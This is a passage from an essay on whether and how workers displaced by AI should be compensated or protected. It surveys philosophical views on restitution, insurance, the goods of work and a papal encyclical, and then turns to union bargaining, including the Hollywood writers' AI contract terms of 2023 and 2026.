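Nozick held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired without violating anyone's rights, or received through voluntary exchange or gift. He accepted taxes only for a minimal state of police, courts and defence. A client who stops buying translations violates nobody's rights, so it looks as though nobody owes the translator anything. But Nozick also accepted that victims of force or fraud are entitled to compensation, and Nye uses this to build an ingenious argument:

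1. For a libertarian, taxing people to pay for more than a minimal state is theft.
2. Governments funded much AI research from such taxes, partly paid by workers whom AI now threatens.
3. People are entitled to restitution for what others stole from them.
4. The state, or the high earners who gain most from the technology, therefore owes these workers restitution.

A libertarian could accept all four steps and still conclude that workers are owed very little for being displaced. A plumber whose job is safe also paid for the research, and so did the shareholders of AI companies. The debt would depend on how much tax a person had paid, and a graduate who has never been hired has paid hardly any. Nye also argues that many vulnerable workers are poor because others robbed or enslaved their ancestors, but that claim isn't about automation either.

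Nye has a stronger argument based on John Locke's condition that someone who takes unowned things must leave "enough, and as good" for others. He imagines five shipwrecked people swimming towards an island full of coconuts. Bill gets there first, claims all of it and will let the others land only if they become his slaves. Surely Bill has no right to do that. Nye concludes that people who can easily save others from destitution may not refuse if their wealth goes back to an acquisition that left those others unable to escape destitution themselves. He thinks this applies to the high earners who have gained most from AI.

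This argument applies only to destitution, however, and a former translator who works in a shop is not destitute. The same limit applies to Nye's argument to moderates, who accept mild coercion to prevent enormous harm at trivial cost. In his example, a man called Joe won't wade into a pond to save a drowning child until someone threatens to ruin his $200 shoes. Nye's last argument to libertarians is that they must let governments tax people to stop them harming others through climate change. He would spend the money on a green programme that also creates jobs, but by his own account the jobs would be a side effect. Nye makes a good case that people of very different politics should support a floor, but he leaves out most of what a professional loses while she is still above it.

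### What people would insure against

Tom Parr, a political philosopher at Warwick, starts from the fact that people disagree about whether work is good for them, which is the obvious reason to help them back into jobs. Some think free time or caring for a family is just as valuable. The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that a right to meaningful work "arbitrarily privileges" people who prize job satisfaction over those who prize other things, though he later abandoned the objection. Parr takes it seriously because he believes citizens should be able to understand and accept the reasons for the laws that govern them. In his view, people who are free to think for themselves will never all agree on what a good life is, so governments should avoid relying on any contested view of it, even a true one.

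Parr borrows his solution from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked what insurance people would buy in a fair market. Everyone there has the same amount to spend, and insurers offer everyone the same terms. Buyers know how common a misfortune is on average, but not how likely it is to happen to them. Buyers and insurers know what each policy costs and how well it works. No such market exists, so a government has to estimate what people would have bought and provide roughly that. Parr accepts that it can't do this person by person and will usually have to rely on widely shared preferences.

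Since most people work mainly for the income, they would first buy unemployment benefits and pay for them through income tax. But nearly all also want other things from a job, such as practising a difficult skill, spending time with colleagues and winning approval from customers. Benefits replace none of these, so Parr expects most people to insure for a chance of another job too, through retraining and through economic policies that create jobs for the people who retrain. He adds in a footnote that a basic income would probably be popular as well, partly because people could spend it on training.

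Suppose, for illustration, that each worker has a one-in-ten chance, over a thirty-year career, of a displacement that costs $90,000 in lost pay. Insurance against the whole loss would cost an average of $9,000 per worker, or $300 a year. Adding a $20,000 retraining course for each displaced worker would cost about $67 a year more, which many people would probably pay. Suppose also that a tax on automation would halve the risk but cost each worker $1,000 a year in higher prices and lost growth. The tax would prevent an average loss of only $150 a year per worker, so few would choose it.

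Parr rejects automation taxes for this kind of reason but, like Mill, would consider slowing machines down if they came very quickly. For Parr, that means far faster than when he wrote, some months before ChatGPT appeared. If workers had a nine-in-ten chance of displacement, the same tax would prevent an average loss of $1,350 a year and would be worth its cost.

Parr justifies taxpayer funding for retraining by arguing that most taxpayers would have wanted this protection for themselves, so he does not have to claim that a job is better than leisure. Someone who would happily never work again may feel this makes little difference, since she pays the tax anyway. Parr admits that relying on what the average buyer would choose is less than ideal. His case for job creation also depends on a factual claim about what people want from work, so it would weaken if most people stopped wanting jobs.

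Parr assumed that his scheme would mostly move money from high-skilled to low-skilled people. The argument doesn't need this assumption, because the buyers don't know their own risk, so a future lawyer would want cover too. But she might not want much. People who had equal sums to spend and didn't know their future job would probably insure for a decent income and a fair chance of other work. I doubt many would pay to guarantee a data scientist's $113,000.

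The approach fits the case of graduates who are never hired better than most other approaches do. Parr is concerned with people who "become or remain" unemployed, and the imaginary policy doesn't require anyone to have held a job first. It is less clear what Sarah Michele would get, since she still has some work at lower rates. Buyers in the same market might well want wage insurance, though Parr does not discuss it. He describes his conclusion as a minimum and thinks self-respect, for example, may justify doing more.

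### Rights, and who would have to honour them

In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, the South African political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat proposes a qualified right that protects people's ability to work, to know where the things they consume come from and to make their own decisions. He does not want to ban machines, but he wants the law to require firms, or public money at least to encourage them, to exhaust every possibility of saving jobs and wages before they automate.

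The word "every" is a problem because a firm can nearly always save a job by not buying the machine. A court would need to know how much cost is too much, and Bhorat does not say. He also points to European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. When software decides on a loan, that right belongs to the applicant and not to the loan officer whom the software replaced, although enforcing it may keep a few loan officers in work.

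The right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives nobody a claim to a particular job. A government could probably satisfy it by keeping unemployment low and paying decent benefits, even if every translator in the country had to find other work.

Bhorat puts the duty on employers, who decide to automate, know which people will lose their jobs and usually save money by doing so. This makes sense for Dukaan, but less sense for freelancers, who have clients but no employer, and for graduates, who have neither. A new company that uses AI from its first day would have no staff to protect and so no duty, which would give it an advantage over older firms. The Translation Bureau might even count as a model employer under Bhorat's rule, since it plans to dismiss nobody, even though 339 posts will disappear.

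AI developers gain from every displacement their products make possible, which is one reason to think they should pay the displaced workers. However, a developer doesn't know what its customers will do with a general-purpose system. The same kind of software cut Sarah Michele's income and gave Siân a second draft to choose from. A levy on each sale would charge both uses equally, and a levy on each job lost would require someone to establish why the job was lost.

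That leaves the state, which Mill thought responsible and which can reach people who never had an employer. It still has to decide whose money to use. Arnet compares technological unemployment to a natural disaster and suggests treating it like one, with help afterwards or a basic income in advance. This is a good argument for helping people without asking who was at fault. But unlike an earthquake, replacing writers is something firms choose to do to save money on pay. If the state covers the translators' loss of 40 from general taxation, the translators contribute to it, and the winners may keep nearly all of their 100. A 40% tax on the gains would instead cover the whole loss.

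Whether it is fairer to fund compensation for displaced workers through a tax on profits or through general taxation depends partly on who gains. Arnet expects that if Netflix replaced its writers, executives and large shareholders would get most of the benefit and viewers would get slightly cheaper entertainment. In that case a tax on profits would reach the right people. If competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers, as economists often expect, millions of people each gain a little, and general taxation is a reasonable way to charge them.

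### Whose skills were copied

Some knowledge workers have a claim that does not rest on need or bad luck, because the systems replacing them were trained on their work. Translators at Canada's Translation Bureau wrote the archive used to train GCtranslate as part of their salaried jobs, and the government presumably had every right to keep it. But they were paid to translate documents, and neither side set that pay with a tool that could do the translating in mind.

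A firm that asks its staff to record how they do their jobs, and hides that it is building their replacement, has arguably used treachery, which is one of Mill's exceptions, so his argument would not protect it. Nobody seems to have deceived the Canadian translators in this way, since they must have written much of the archive before anyone planned the tool. Sarah Michele knew roughly what her work for Google would lead to. She and the translators would have to argue that they received too little, which is harder to prove than deceit.

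Syed AbuMusab, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks that skilled knowledge workers have no stronger complaint than other displaced workers. In an opinion column, *Generative AI and human labor* (2023), he examines the charge that image generators steal from artists. If using finished pictures is theft, he argues, then human artists who borrow from each other are thieves too. If the theft lies in how the machine works, then the charge applies to many other machines. Engineers modelled robot arms on the movements of car builders, whose skill, in his view, belonged to them just as a picture belongs to the artist. When robots took over, Fiat advertised its cars with the slogan "Hand built by robots", and the usual advice to the workers was to retrain. He concludes that the special concern for artists, writers and academics reflects class, because people regard some skills as sacred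 and others as replaceable.

AbuMusab is right about the double standard, but his comparison between human and machine borrowing overlooks scale. An artist who learns from others becomes one more artist, while a system that learns from all of them can serve nearly all their customers at once. The same is true of robots in a car plant, however, so scale doesn't justify special treatment for professionals. A better distinction is that the law lets people own a text or a picture but not a movement of the arm, which makes it possible to ask permission and to pay by the word. But the law could have drawn the line elsewhere, and one might suspect that it protects the kind of work that educated people do.

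AbuMusab says that either all such replacements are theft or none are. Someone who agrees could decide that the car builders had a claim all along. Past neglect is a poor guide to what people deserve, although arguing from it has long been popular. In 1841, during the debate over the Corn Laws, which Kaldor later used as an example, The Spectator remarked that it had never heard of a proposal to compensate hand-loom weavers for the power loom. It used this as a reason to give most landlords and farmers nothing either.

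Even if professionals and factory workers have equal claims, the factory workers may need the money sooner. Parr points out that even a short spell without work can be devastating for people who have few savings and poor prospects of another job. Cashiers are more likely to be in that position than most software engineers, though perhaps no more likely than freelance translators.

Payments for training data would not closely match who has been displaced. A retired translator who wrote thousands of pages of the data would get the most, although she has lost nothing to AI, while a graduate who never got a first commission would get nothing, having written none of it. AbuMusab hopes that writers and artists, who are louder and more influential than the factory workers before them, will bring about policies that help everyone AI affects. A fee for their texts would go only to people who have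 published something, so it would not help workers such as cashiers.

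## The view that people lose something income cannot replace

Suppose a levy on translation software paid a displaced translator every dollar she would have earned before retirement. Several philosophers, and since May 2026 the Pope, think she would still have lost something important. She would no longer be getting better at a difficult craft, or working with colleagues who understand it to produce texts that people need.

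### Four goods besides pay

Gheaus and Herzog (2016), in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, name four goods that people get from a job besides pay. Excellence means developing a skill and doing something well with it. Social contribution means doing something that other people need, community means working with others on fairly equal terms, and recognition means having other people's regard. A job can offer some of these without the others. A gravedigger who works alone can see that her work matters, though she gets little respect for it. Some people in finance before the 2008 crash had skill, colleagues and status, but their work was useless or even harmful.

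Gheaus and Herzog think these goods are a matter of justice because most people want at least some of them as part of a good life, would not accept a substitute, and can't buy them. An employer can pay to replace clothes ruined at work, but no payment will make someone good at Indonesian. Most people also have to work long hours for a living, which leaves them little chance of finding these goods elsewhere. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that a labour market is unjust if it systematically keeps people from the goods of work when a better arrangement is possible.

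Gheaus and Herzog make no special claim for the professions, but professionals might have more to lose than most. A translator spends years learning her craft, and readers depend on her getting it right. In a large bureau, she also learns from colleagues who can tell a good sentence from a passable one, and their respect means the most to her. Gheaus and Herzog observe that the worst-paid jobs are often the least attractive in other ways too, contrary to Adam Smith's view that attractive jobs would pay less because more people would want them. A professional who has to take a worse job can therefore lose pay and several other goods at once.

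The pattern has plenty of exceptions. Many freelancers work alone, and some analysts write reports that nobody reads. A refuse collector's contribution is more obvious than an advertising copywriter's. The data scientist who became a school counsellor under Sperling's plan might contribute more than before and like her colleagues better, but she would be a beginner again.

The argument also gives displaced professionals less support than it first seems to. It depends on people having too little time to find the goods of work elsewhere, and Gheaus and Herzog concede that much shorter hours or a basic income would weaken it. A translator who lost her job but kept full pay would have plenty of time. Gheaus and Herzog expect their proposals to matter most to people who are unqualified, older, ill or unable to move. They also want the goods of work distributed fairly, and professionals have probably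 had more than their share. Among the workers AI has affected, the argument fits Sarah Michele best. She still works, but she mostly corrects machine translations for lower pay, so she has neither the free time nor much of what made the job good.

### The Pope's case for work

Leo XIV (2026) goes further in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out the Church's teaching, and he published this one on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, which began modern Catholic teaching on labour. He describes work as "a requirement of the human condition" and a continuation of God's creation. He argues that financial help may be necessary in an emergency but can't be the only response, because the goal is for people to live with dignity through their own work. He warns that a technically advanced society that gives jobs to only a few people would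 force the rest into inactivity and leave them humanly and culturally poorer.

Leo welcomes machines that take over exhausting, repetitive or dangerous tasks. But he makes protecting employment the general rule, and writes that "the pursuit of greater profits cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs". He wants every introduction of AI to come with verifiable measures that protect workers' employment, retraining and participation. He also rejects the idea that an economy should first create wealth and leave politicians to share it out afterwards, and so disagrees with Kaldor, who left compensation to them.

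Leo does not say when job cuts become systematic, or who should verify a firm's measures. Dukaan's replacement of 90% of its support staff would presumably break his rule. The Translation Bureau is a harder case, as it was under Bhorat's rule. Its union could complain that the Bureau left workers out of the decision, but the graduates it will never hire have no jobs to protect. Leo separately says that young people form their identity and learn responsibility through work, and he asks for realistic ways for them to enter the workforce. But he puts that duty mainly on the state, and says little about what a firm owes people it has not hired.

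*Magnifica Humanitas*, an opinion piece on the Catholic website Catholic Stand, objects that Pope Leo XIV's chapter on work relies on "the categories of 1891 and 1981", the years of *Rerum Novarum* and of John Paul II's encyclical on labour. Both encyclicals assume that people normally work for wages, which AI may change. The critic wanted Leo to start from Genesis, where God puts man in the garden to tend it, and to describe forms of work that would survive the end of paid labour, such as care, stewardship and worship.

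The criticism is partly unfair. Leo says that where work is disappearing, societies must rethink what it is and how it relates to citizenship, and he admits that unions and cooperatives alone are no longer enough. But he doesn't say what the new idea of work should be, and nearly all of his proposals concern employees and employers. These proposals fit the present better than the critic allows, since most people still need a wage to pay the rent, but like Bhorat's rule, they fit freelancers badly.

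### Leisure, care and games

If care and worship count as work, people can have the goods of work without a job. John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about automation, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on theology. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) quotes at length from a 2017 paper in which he notes that people already find the same four goods in hobbies, leisure and voluntary activities. He argues that they would find more of them there if they didn't have to spend their days earning money. He also thinks paid work is bad for people in ways that are hard to fix, because employers give orders and workers have little freedom. On this view, people could find excellence and community more easily in a world where machines do the work.

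Sarah Michele's work for charities shows how this might happen. If she had a secure income from elsewhere, she could interpret for victims of modern slavery without charging, and she would keep the skill, the contribution and probably the gratitude. The reply is weaker for a tax lawyer, since few people practise tax law unpaid.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, accept most of Danaher's argument but make an exception for social contribution. They define work as any activity, paid or unpaid, that other people need for their own plans. Raising a child counts, because society depends on it, but a round of golf to cheer up a friend does not. If robots did nearly all the necessary work, people could still become excellent athletes or enjoy the company of a club, but few could do something that strangers relied on. Tyssedal (2023), in *Good Work*, gives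 a reason to take this loss seriously, arguing that most people want to realise themselves through work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that contributing matters now because people depend on each other's labour. If that dependence ended, they think contributing would matter less, and they doubt that people would miss it. That may be right about people born into such a world. But they say their argument doesn't cover the near future, so it doesn't apply to a programmer who loses his job while his neighbours still go to work.

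The reply is weakest when it relies on games. Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) defends a future in which people devote themselves to games. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Ober and Tasioulas, in *Work, Play, Reality*, an Oxford essay from June 2024, deny that games can replace the achievement people find in work, which they define as using one's powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end. Games are difficult but usually lack a worthwhile end, since it matters little whether a ball goes into a hole. They add that people mostly play for fun, like factory workers who kick a ball about at lunch without trying to achieve athletic greatness.

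This argument explains why some people in well-paid, demanding office jobs still find them pointless. It is a good objection to a life spent playing golf, but not to volunteering, looking after a parent or running a town's flood defences, which all have worthwhile ends. Ober and Tasioulas also argue that a basic income would not bring back the friendships and self-respect that people get from work. They would rather give workers a say in how firms use AI, as German employees have through their seats on company boards.

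### Sharing out the work that remains

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect that people will still have to do a lot of care work after automation. Robots may eventually change nappies and drive children to practice, but they don't love the child or sympathise with a lonely old man, and parents do much of their loving during such tasks.

Women do most care work now, and Althorpe and Finneron-Burns don't think free time would change that. They cite Australian figures showing that in families where the mother has a job and the father stays at home, fathers do 19 hours of childcare a week and mothers do 21. They would consider a compulsory care service, in which everybody does a share either at home or for strangers. They admit that this would force some people to do care work, but think it fair because men who refuse are living off other people's labour.

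Their proposal would share out a burden, but not the professional jobs that AI makes scarce. Gheaus and Herzog's remark about shorter hours suggests how a country could share those jobs. If a bureau has work for only ten of its twenty translators, it can keep ten full-time, or keep all twenty half-time with public money making up part of their pay. Under the second plan, all twenty keep their colleagues and some practice at the craft, and it may be easier to take on a beginner. The plan would cost more, and some of the best translators would probably leave for full-time jobs. But it would preserve the goods of work better than dismissing ten people and giving them the same money.

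### People caught in the middle

Lucas Scripter, a philosopher in Hong Kong, accepts that people could live meaningful lives without jobs. But he objects that the people now losing their jobs have built their lives around work, in a society that still admires it. A man whose neighbours all have jobs is likely to take unemployment as a sign that he has failed. A designer with twenty years' experience can't simply decide to find the same meaning in music, for which she may have neither the training nor the interest. Other sources of meaning exist, but a particular person may be unable to use them, which Scripter calls the accessibility problem.

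He adds two terms for losses AI might cause. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning, and a "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. A translator who loses her job to a cheaper agency suffers a meaning whack but can look for another translating job. If software takes over most translation within a few years, she suffers both. The speed makes it hard for her to adapt, and the scale leaves her no similar work to move to.

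Scripter's argument is a serious problem for the labour-market view, because it applies even if the translator quickly finds another job at the same pay. It also explains why a basic income might help her but leave much of the loss. It is strongest for someone like Sarah Michele, who was looking to retrain at 46. It applies less to graduates who have never worked in the profession, though a student who has spent five years learning to translate has already committed part of her life to it.

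The argument does not show that the lost work was valuable. A person can build an identity around a job that did nobody any good, and losing it may hurt just as much. Scripter admits that some people adapt easily, so only studies of well-being can show how common lasting losses are. He relies on Anne Case and Angus Deaton's account of "deaths of despair", which concerns working-class Americans, who had fewer savings and fewer choices than most programmers. If the harm comes from breaking up lives already built around work, it should fade as new generations grow up expecting something else. The harm would then be a reason to slow the change, which Scripter favours, but not a reason to keep the old jobs for ever.

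### Would holding AI back protect self-esteem?

Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, argue that slowing or stopping AI would fail to protect what people get from work. They describe four ways of taking pride in a job. A janitor may be proud of supporting his family, and a novelist of impressing an old friend. Sherlock Holmes takes pride in using abilities that hardly anyone else has. A radiologist may be proud of saving lives by finding cancer early.

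Cordasco and Véliz first imagine that firms go on developing AI but are not allowed to use it where it would replace people. The janitor then knows that a machine could clean better and that a basic income would support his family anyway, so he has his job as a favour. The radiologist knows that her patients would do better with the machine, and if she cares about them she might feel bound to campaign for it. Holmes can still enjoy solving puzzles, though he is no longer uniquely suited to it. Workers might protect their pride by telling themselves that the machine isn't so good, but to Cordasco and Véliz, pride that depends on a false belief seems worthless. They compare it to Robert Nozick's imagined machine that gives people any experience they like, which most people would not want to plug into for the same reason.

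Cordasco and Véliz's second case is a halt to AI development itself. If nobody ever builds the better machine, the radiologist can't be sure that it would have beaten her, so her pride survives. They reject this option because they think the United States and China would never agree to it and because it would mean giving up AI's benefits, including relief from jobs that many people dislike. These may be good reasons, but they don't show that a halt would fail to protect self-esteem.

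For many professionals, however, it is now too late for a halt in AI development to help. Translators already know what the software can do, and a halt would not make them forget it. They are in the janitor's position, so the first argument applies to them.

How far that argument goes depends on why someone takes pride in her work. Most people know they aren't the best at what they do. An average translator can still be proud because the best translators can't do all the work, so people need her. Software that can serve any number of clients removes that reason for pride, at least where it is as good as she is. If it still makes mistakes that only she can catch, a rule that a qualified person must check official translations isn't a favour to her, because people need her to do the checking.

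Cordasco and Véliz are right that banning a better machine can't protect the pride of being needed. But they consider only self-esteem, and a ban could still preserve excellence and community. Translators who know that a machine could replace them may still improve at their work and enjoy each other's company. These benefits may or may not justify the burden a ban puts on everyone else, but they probably don't when patients' lives are at stake.

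Their alternative is a life that combines play and excellence, in which people become better friends, relatives and citizens, for example by sitting in citizens' assemblies. But if knowing that a machine could do better spoils the radiologist's pride, it may also spoil a citizen's pride in drafting a housing policy. *All Play and No Work?* argues similarly that the mere existence of AI systems able to do research and art would undermine the value of these activities, even if people carried on with them. Friendship is less vulnerable to this problem, because people usually want a friend and not just good advice.

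### Translation as a practice

The losses discussed so far fall on particular people, but Tilleczek (2025), in *Practice or Product?*, argues that translation itself is at risk. He leaves aside whether AI can replace human translators and focuses on the "training milieu", the culture and institutions in which people learn to translate. He claims that AI degrades this milieu and so destroys the habits, abilities and way of life that make up the practice, and that regulation making AI fairer, greener and more transparent would not prevent this.

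The Translation Bureau's plans show how this loss could happen. If nobody replaces the people who retire, experienced translators have fewer beginners to teach, and eventually there are fewer experienced translators. Translators who learned from experienced colleagues produced the archive behind GCtranslate. Compensating those who lose out would not restore this way of learning, which no single translator owned.

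Practices have disappeared before without much injustice. Few people think the world owes anything to the art of copying manuscripts, though Mill thought it owed something to the copyists. Tilleczek therefore needs to explain why translation matters more. *Practice or Product?* argues that AI threatens the human ability to think and communicate in general, which is hard to accept because many people think perfectly well in one language. A narrower and more convincing reason is that somebody has to be able to tell when a translation is wrong. French-speaking Canadians depend on that whenever the government writes to them. A few hundred well-trained people might be enough to preserve that ability, which would justify protecting some posts and apprenticeships but not every translator's job.

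Cordasco and Véliz's argument does not count against this proposal. An apprentice who knows that her post depends on public money may be less proud of it, but she still learns to translate.

### Should the state take sides?

Arneson objected that a state which promotes interesting work is not neutral between ways of life, and his objection applies to much of this. If the government keeps AI out of an office so that staff can go on enjoying their craft, people who would rather have more free time or higher pay must give those up for somebody else's idea of a good life.

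Gheaus and Herzog answer that existing labour markets aren't neutral in their effects either, since they suit people who care mainly about money and have no children or parents to look after. But as they recognise, neutrality concerns the reasons behind a policy and not its effects, so this doesn't defeat the objection. In the end they reject strict neutrality and accept that the goods of work make people's lives better, at least for people who want them. Most readers would probably agree, but somebody who believes in strict neutrality has no reason to.

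Althorpe and Finneron-Burns reply that if people can find excellence and community only in jobs, society already favours those who like jobs, so it would be fairer to give people other ways to find both. This argument supports a basic income more than it supports protecting professions.

The objection is strongest against policies that keep people in jobs because work is supposed to be good for them. It is weaker against policies that give people a choice, such as the option of shorter hours. Parr's imaginary insurance market can justify retraining without ranking ways of life. French speakers' need to read their government's letters can justify public money for training translators. Leo XIV's belief that work is part of human beings' purpose could not justify a law to a strict neutralist, but people of any faith or none could accept reasons for many of the measures he asks for, including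 training and better routes into a first job.

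## The view that bargaining power matters more than moral argument

Leo XIV asks employers not to sacrifice jobs for profit, but employers are free to ignore him. People who call AI "a labour issue" argue that employers change course when a decision becomes expensive or when the people they depend on refuse to carry it out, and that appeals to conscience rarely cause either. Jon Schleuss, who leads the NewsGuild, a union of American journalists, argued in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that "AI is something we can negotiate", but that workers without a union and a contract "have no say".

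A firm that could save $10 million a year by replacing its writers with software has a financial incentive to do so. An open letter from academics, like the one CAPE publicised in Canada, does not change that incentive. A strike that would cost the firm $30 million would change it, as would a contract that requires the firm to pay writers the same fee whether or not it uses the software. Bargaining power is the ability to change the firm's financial incentives.

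The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank close to the unions, holds an economist's version of this view. It doubts that AI directly threatens wages and employment, and thinks AI could raise workers' living standards if they regained power in the labour market. It considers the details of AI policy much less important. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and journalist, is angrier. In *Cory Doctorow*, an interview with Lacy for the British magazine Red Pepper, he says that workers who choose a tool use it to do better work, while bosses who impose one want more output for less money. He calls a worker who chooses the tool a centaur, and one who has it imposed on them a "reverse centaur", who steps in wherever the machine fails.

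This gives another explanation of why similar software helped Siân and hurt Sarah Michele, whose clients can simply email somebody else.

### Rewriting as a cheaper name for writing

In May 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, went on strike. One reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Your boss wants AI to replace you* (2023), was the fear that studios would downgrade writers to reworking AI-generated scripts. Screenwriters' minimum fees are higher for a first screenplay than for a rewrite of somebody else's. A studio could therefore generate a poor draft and pay a writer the lower rewrite fee, even if she had to invent the whole story again.

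The Column's *“AI” Hype as Pretext for Labor Misclassification*, a post from the time of the strike, compares this to ride-hailing firms classing their drivers as independent contractors. It imagines a producer who gives a writer 130 pages of random words typed by a monkey and offers her the lower fee for "rewriting" them, although the pages save her no work.

The post was written on the assumption that AI drafts would be nearly as useless as the monkey's, which is no longer safe. Suppose a script earns 100 and a rewrite 40. If the draft is useless, the writer does the whole job and loses 60 because it is called a rewrite. If the draft halves her work, a fee of 50 would keep her hourly pay the same, so calling the job a rewrite costs her only 10. The other 50 of the cut is a real saving, and the dispute is about who should get it. Sarah Michele's proofreading includes both kinds of draft.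 A contract can cover both by fixing the fee regardless of the draft's quality.

### What the writers won in 2023

The WGA's *The Campaign* compares the guild's demands just before the strike with the studios' offers and the final agreement. The guild wanted to stop AI from writing or rewriting scripts, studios from using AI text as source material, and anyone from training AI on members' work. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, rejected all this and offered annual meetings about advances in technology. After 148 days on strike, the guild got a new section of the contract, Article 72.

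Under the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2023), AI is not a person, so it cannot be a "writer" and nothing it produces counts as "literary material". A company that gives a writer an unpublished AI text to work from must tell her that AI produced it. The company must also ignore that text when it works out her fee, her screen credit and her "separated rights", a group of further rights that normally go to a script's original author. It may not publish an AI text first to get round the rule.

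In the memorandum's example, a company gives Writer A a complete AI screenplay to rewrite. It must pay her at least the minimum for a first screenplay, plus the supplement for a writer who receives no material to start from. If the company then asks Writer B to rewrite A's version, B gets at least the minimum for a rewrite, and A's script counts towards the credits. In the illustration above, A would get at least 100 instead of 40, so the studio would gain nothing by generating a draft just to have her work classed as a rewrite.

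A company may not require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, though it may require the use of a program that detects plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent. Writers can therefore refuse to use AI but cannot insist on using it, so Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* is only partly right that the outcome left them to decide whether and how to use it. If the guild asks, each company must also meet with it at least twice a year to discuss the company's use of AI.

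These provisions fall short of a ban. Article 72 mainly governs what a company owes the writers it hires, and nothing in it expressly prevents a company from filming a script that no writer worked on. WGA's summary for members states that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", but that is true by definition, because whatever AI writes no longer counts as literary material.

Staffing rules, which the studios had refused to discuss before the strike, give television writers some further protection. A series of seven to twelve episodes now needs at least five writers, and a longer one needs six, unless one person writes the whole season. These rules protect jobs as well as fees, but they do less for beginners, because a season of up to six episodes needs only three writers, all of whom must be writer-producers, a senior grade.

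The guild valued its demands at $429 million a year, the studios' last offer before the strike at $86 million and the final agreement at $233 million. By those figures, the writers won about 43% of the difference between that offer and their demands, before subtracting the income they lost in nearly five months without studio work.

The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike is the best evidence for the bargaining view. The writers made the same moral arguments in September as in May, and the main difference was how much their refusal to work had cost the studios. But the AI terms may have been among the easier concessions for the studios to make. Software could not yet write a script worth filming, and the studios were already cautious about copyright. Article 72 of the writers' contract lets them reject any use of AI that might weaken their copyright in a script. The actors had also been on strike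 since July, so the studios could not have filmed much even with finished scripts.

### What changed in 2026

The writers reached their next agreement after about three weeks of talks, without a strike (Fortune, 2026). It runs until 1 May 2030 and keeps Article 72 with one addition. A company that licenses members' scripts for training a commercial AI system must now notify the guild in writing and, if the guild asks, meet it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026).

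That right is only to discuss payment, and it applies only if an unaffiliated firm pays for the licence and trains a system that it offers to the public. A studio that trained a private system on its own archive, much as the Canadian government did with its translators' work, would not have to give notice. The guild still maintains that training on members' scripts may be illegal, and WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists two briefs the guild joined in October 2026 supporting The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

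LRI Online, a consultancy that advises employers, concluded that almost nothing had changed. That is about right for AI, because the guild's priority was its health fund. According to the WGA's summary of the agreement, a contraction in the industry had left fewer writers with jobs and more relying on extended coverage. The companies agreed to contribute another $280 million over four years, while members accepted higher premiums. Most minimum fees will rise by about 11% over the four years, compared with 13% over the previous contract, which lasted less than three years. A union can keep script fees up while the number of scripts falls, but it has less bargaining power when there are fewer jobs.

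One new term deals with relabelling without mentioning AI. A writer who replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay for a high-budget film must now get at least $57,500, which is more than the ordinary rewriting fee. But the higher rate applies only if her contract calls the job a "page-one rewrite", so a studio might avoid it by calling the job something else.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, reached its own agreement on 2 May 2026. Talks had begun in February and stopped for six weeks, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The main AI terms concern "synthetic performers", which AI generates without copying a particular actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reported that producers state they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional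 value" to the film. The union expects this wording and a provision for arbitration to limit such performers to a handful of cases. Much will depend on whether an arbitrator counts cost savings as additional value.

*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that 91.4% of voters approved the contract, but only 19.3% of eligible members voted. A union's threat to strike depends on how many members would join in, so the low turnout may mean the threat is weak, though those who didn't vote may have been content with the contract.

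Some less famous contracts have also limited employers' use of AI. Schleuss told Axios that the NewsGuild had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. When managers at the news company Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, its journalists forced them into arbitration, and the managers dismantled the tools. Without such a clause, American employers clearly must bargain with a union over the effects of an AI layoff, but it is much less clear whether they must bargain over the decision itself.

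### Workers who cannot refuse together

Most American knowledge workers have no such contract. Axios reported that unions represent 11.2% of American workers, but only 4.4% of those in computer occupations and 1.1% of those in finance. One campaigner it quoted blamed an "illusion of protection" that high pay and perks gave white-collar staff at large technology companies. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* urges unions to organise where exposure to AI is highest and membership is lowest.

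Programmers can form a union if enough of them want one, but freelance translators face a legal obstacle because American law treats them as businesses. If they agree on a minimum price per word, or jointly refuse to correct AI output below a certain rate, they may break competition law. Employees who bargain through a union are exempt. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, ruled that the International Association of Conference Interpreters had illegally fixed prices by setting minimum daily rates in the United States.

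Screenwriters move from job to job much as freelancers do, but the law treats them as a studio's employees while they write for it. In return, the studio normally owns the copyright. American playwrights keep the copyright in their plays and, partly for that reason, cannot strike for a minimum fee.

The comparison helps explain why Doctorow expects little from copyright. If a few large companies buy most illustrations, they can make an illustrator sign away any legal right to keep her pictures out of AI training as a condition of getting work. Doctorow points out that Getty Images, which licenses photographs, pays photographers as little as it can, and that publishers take more and more of writers' rights in their contracts. The same problem would weaken Acemoglu and colleagues' proposal to strengthen people's legal claim to their expertise, at least for people who have to sell that claim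 to one of a few buyers.

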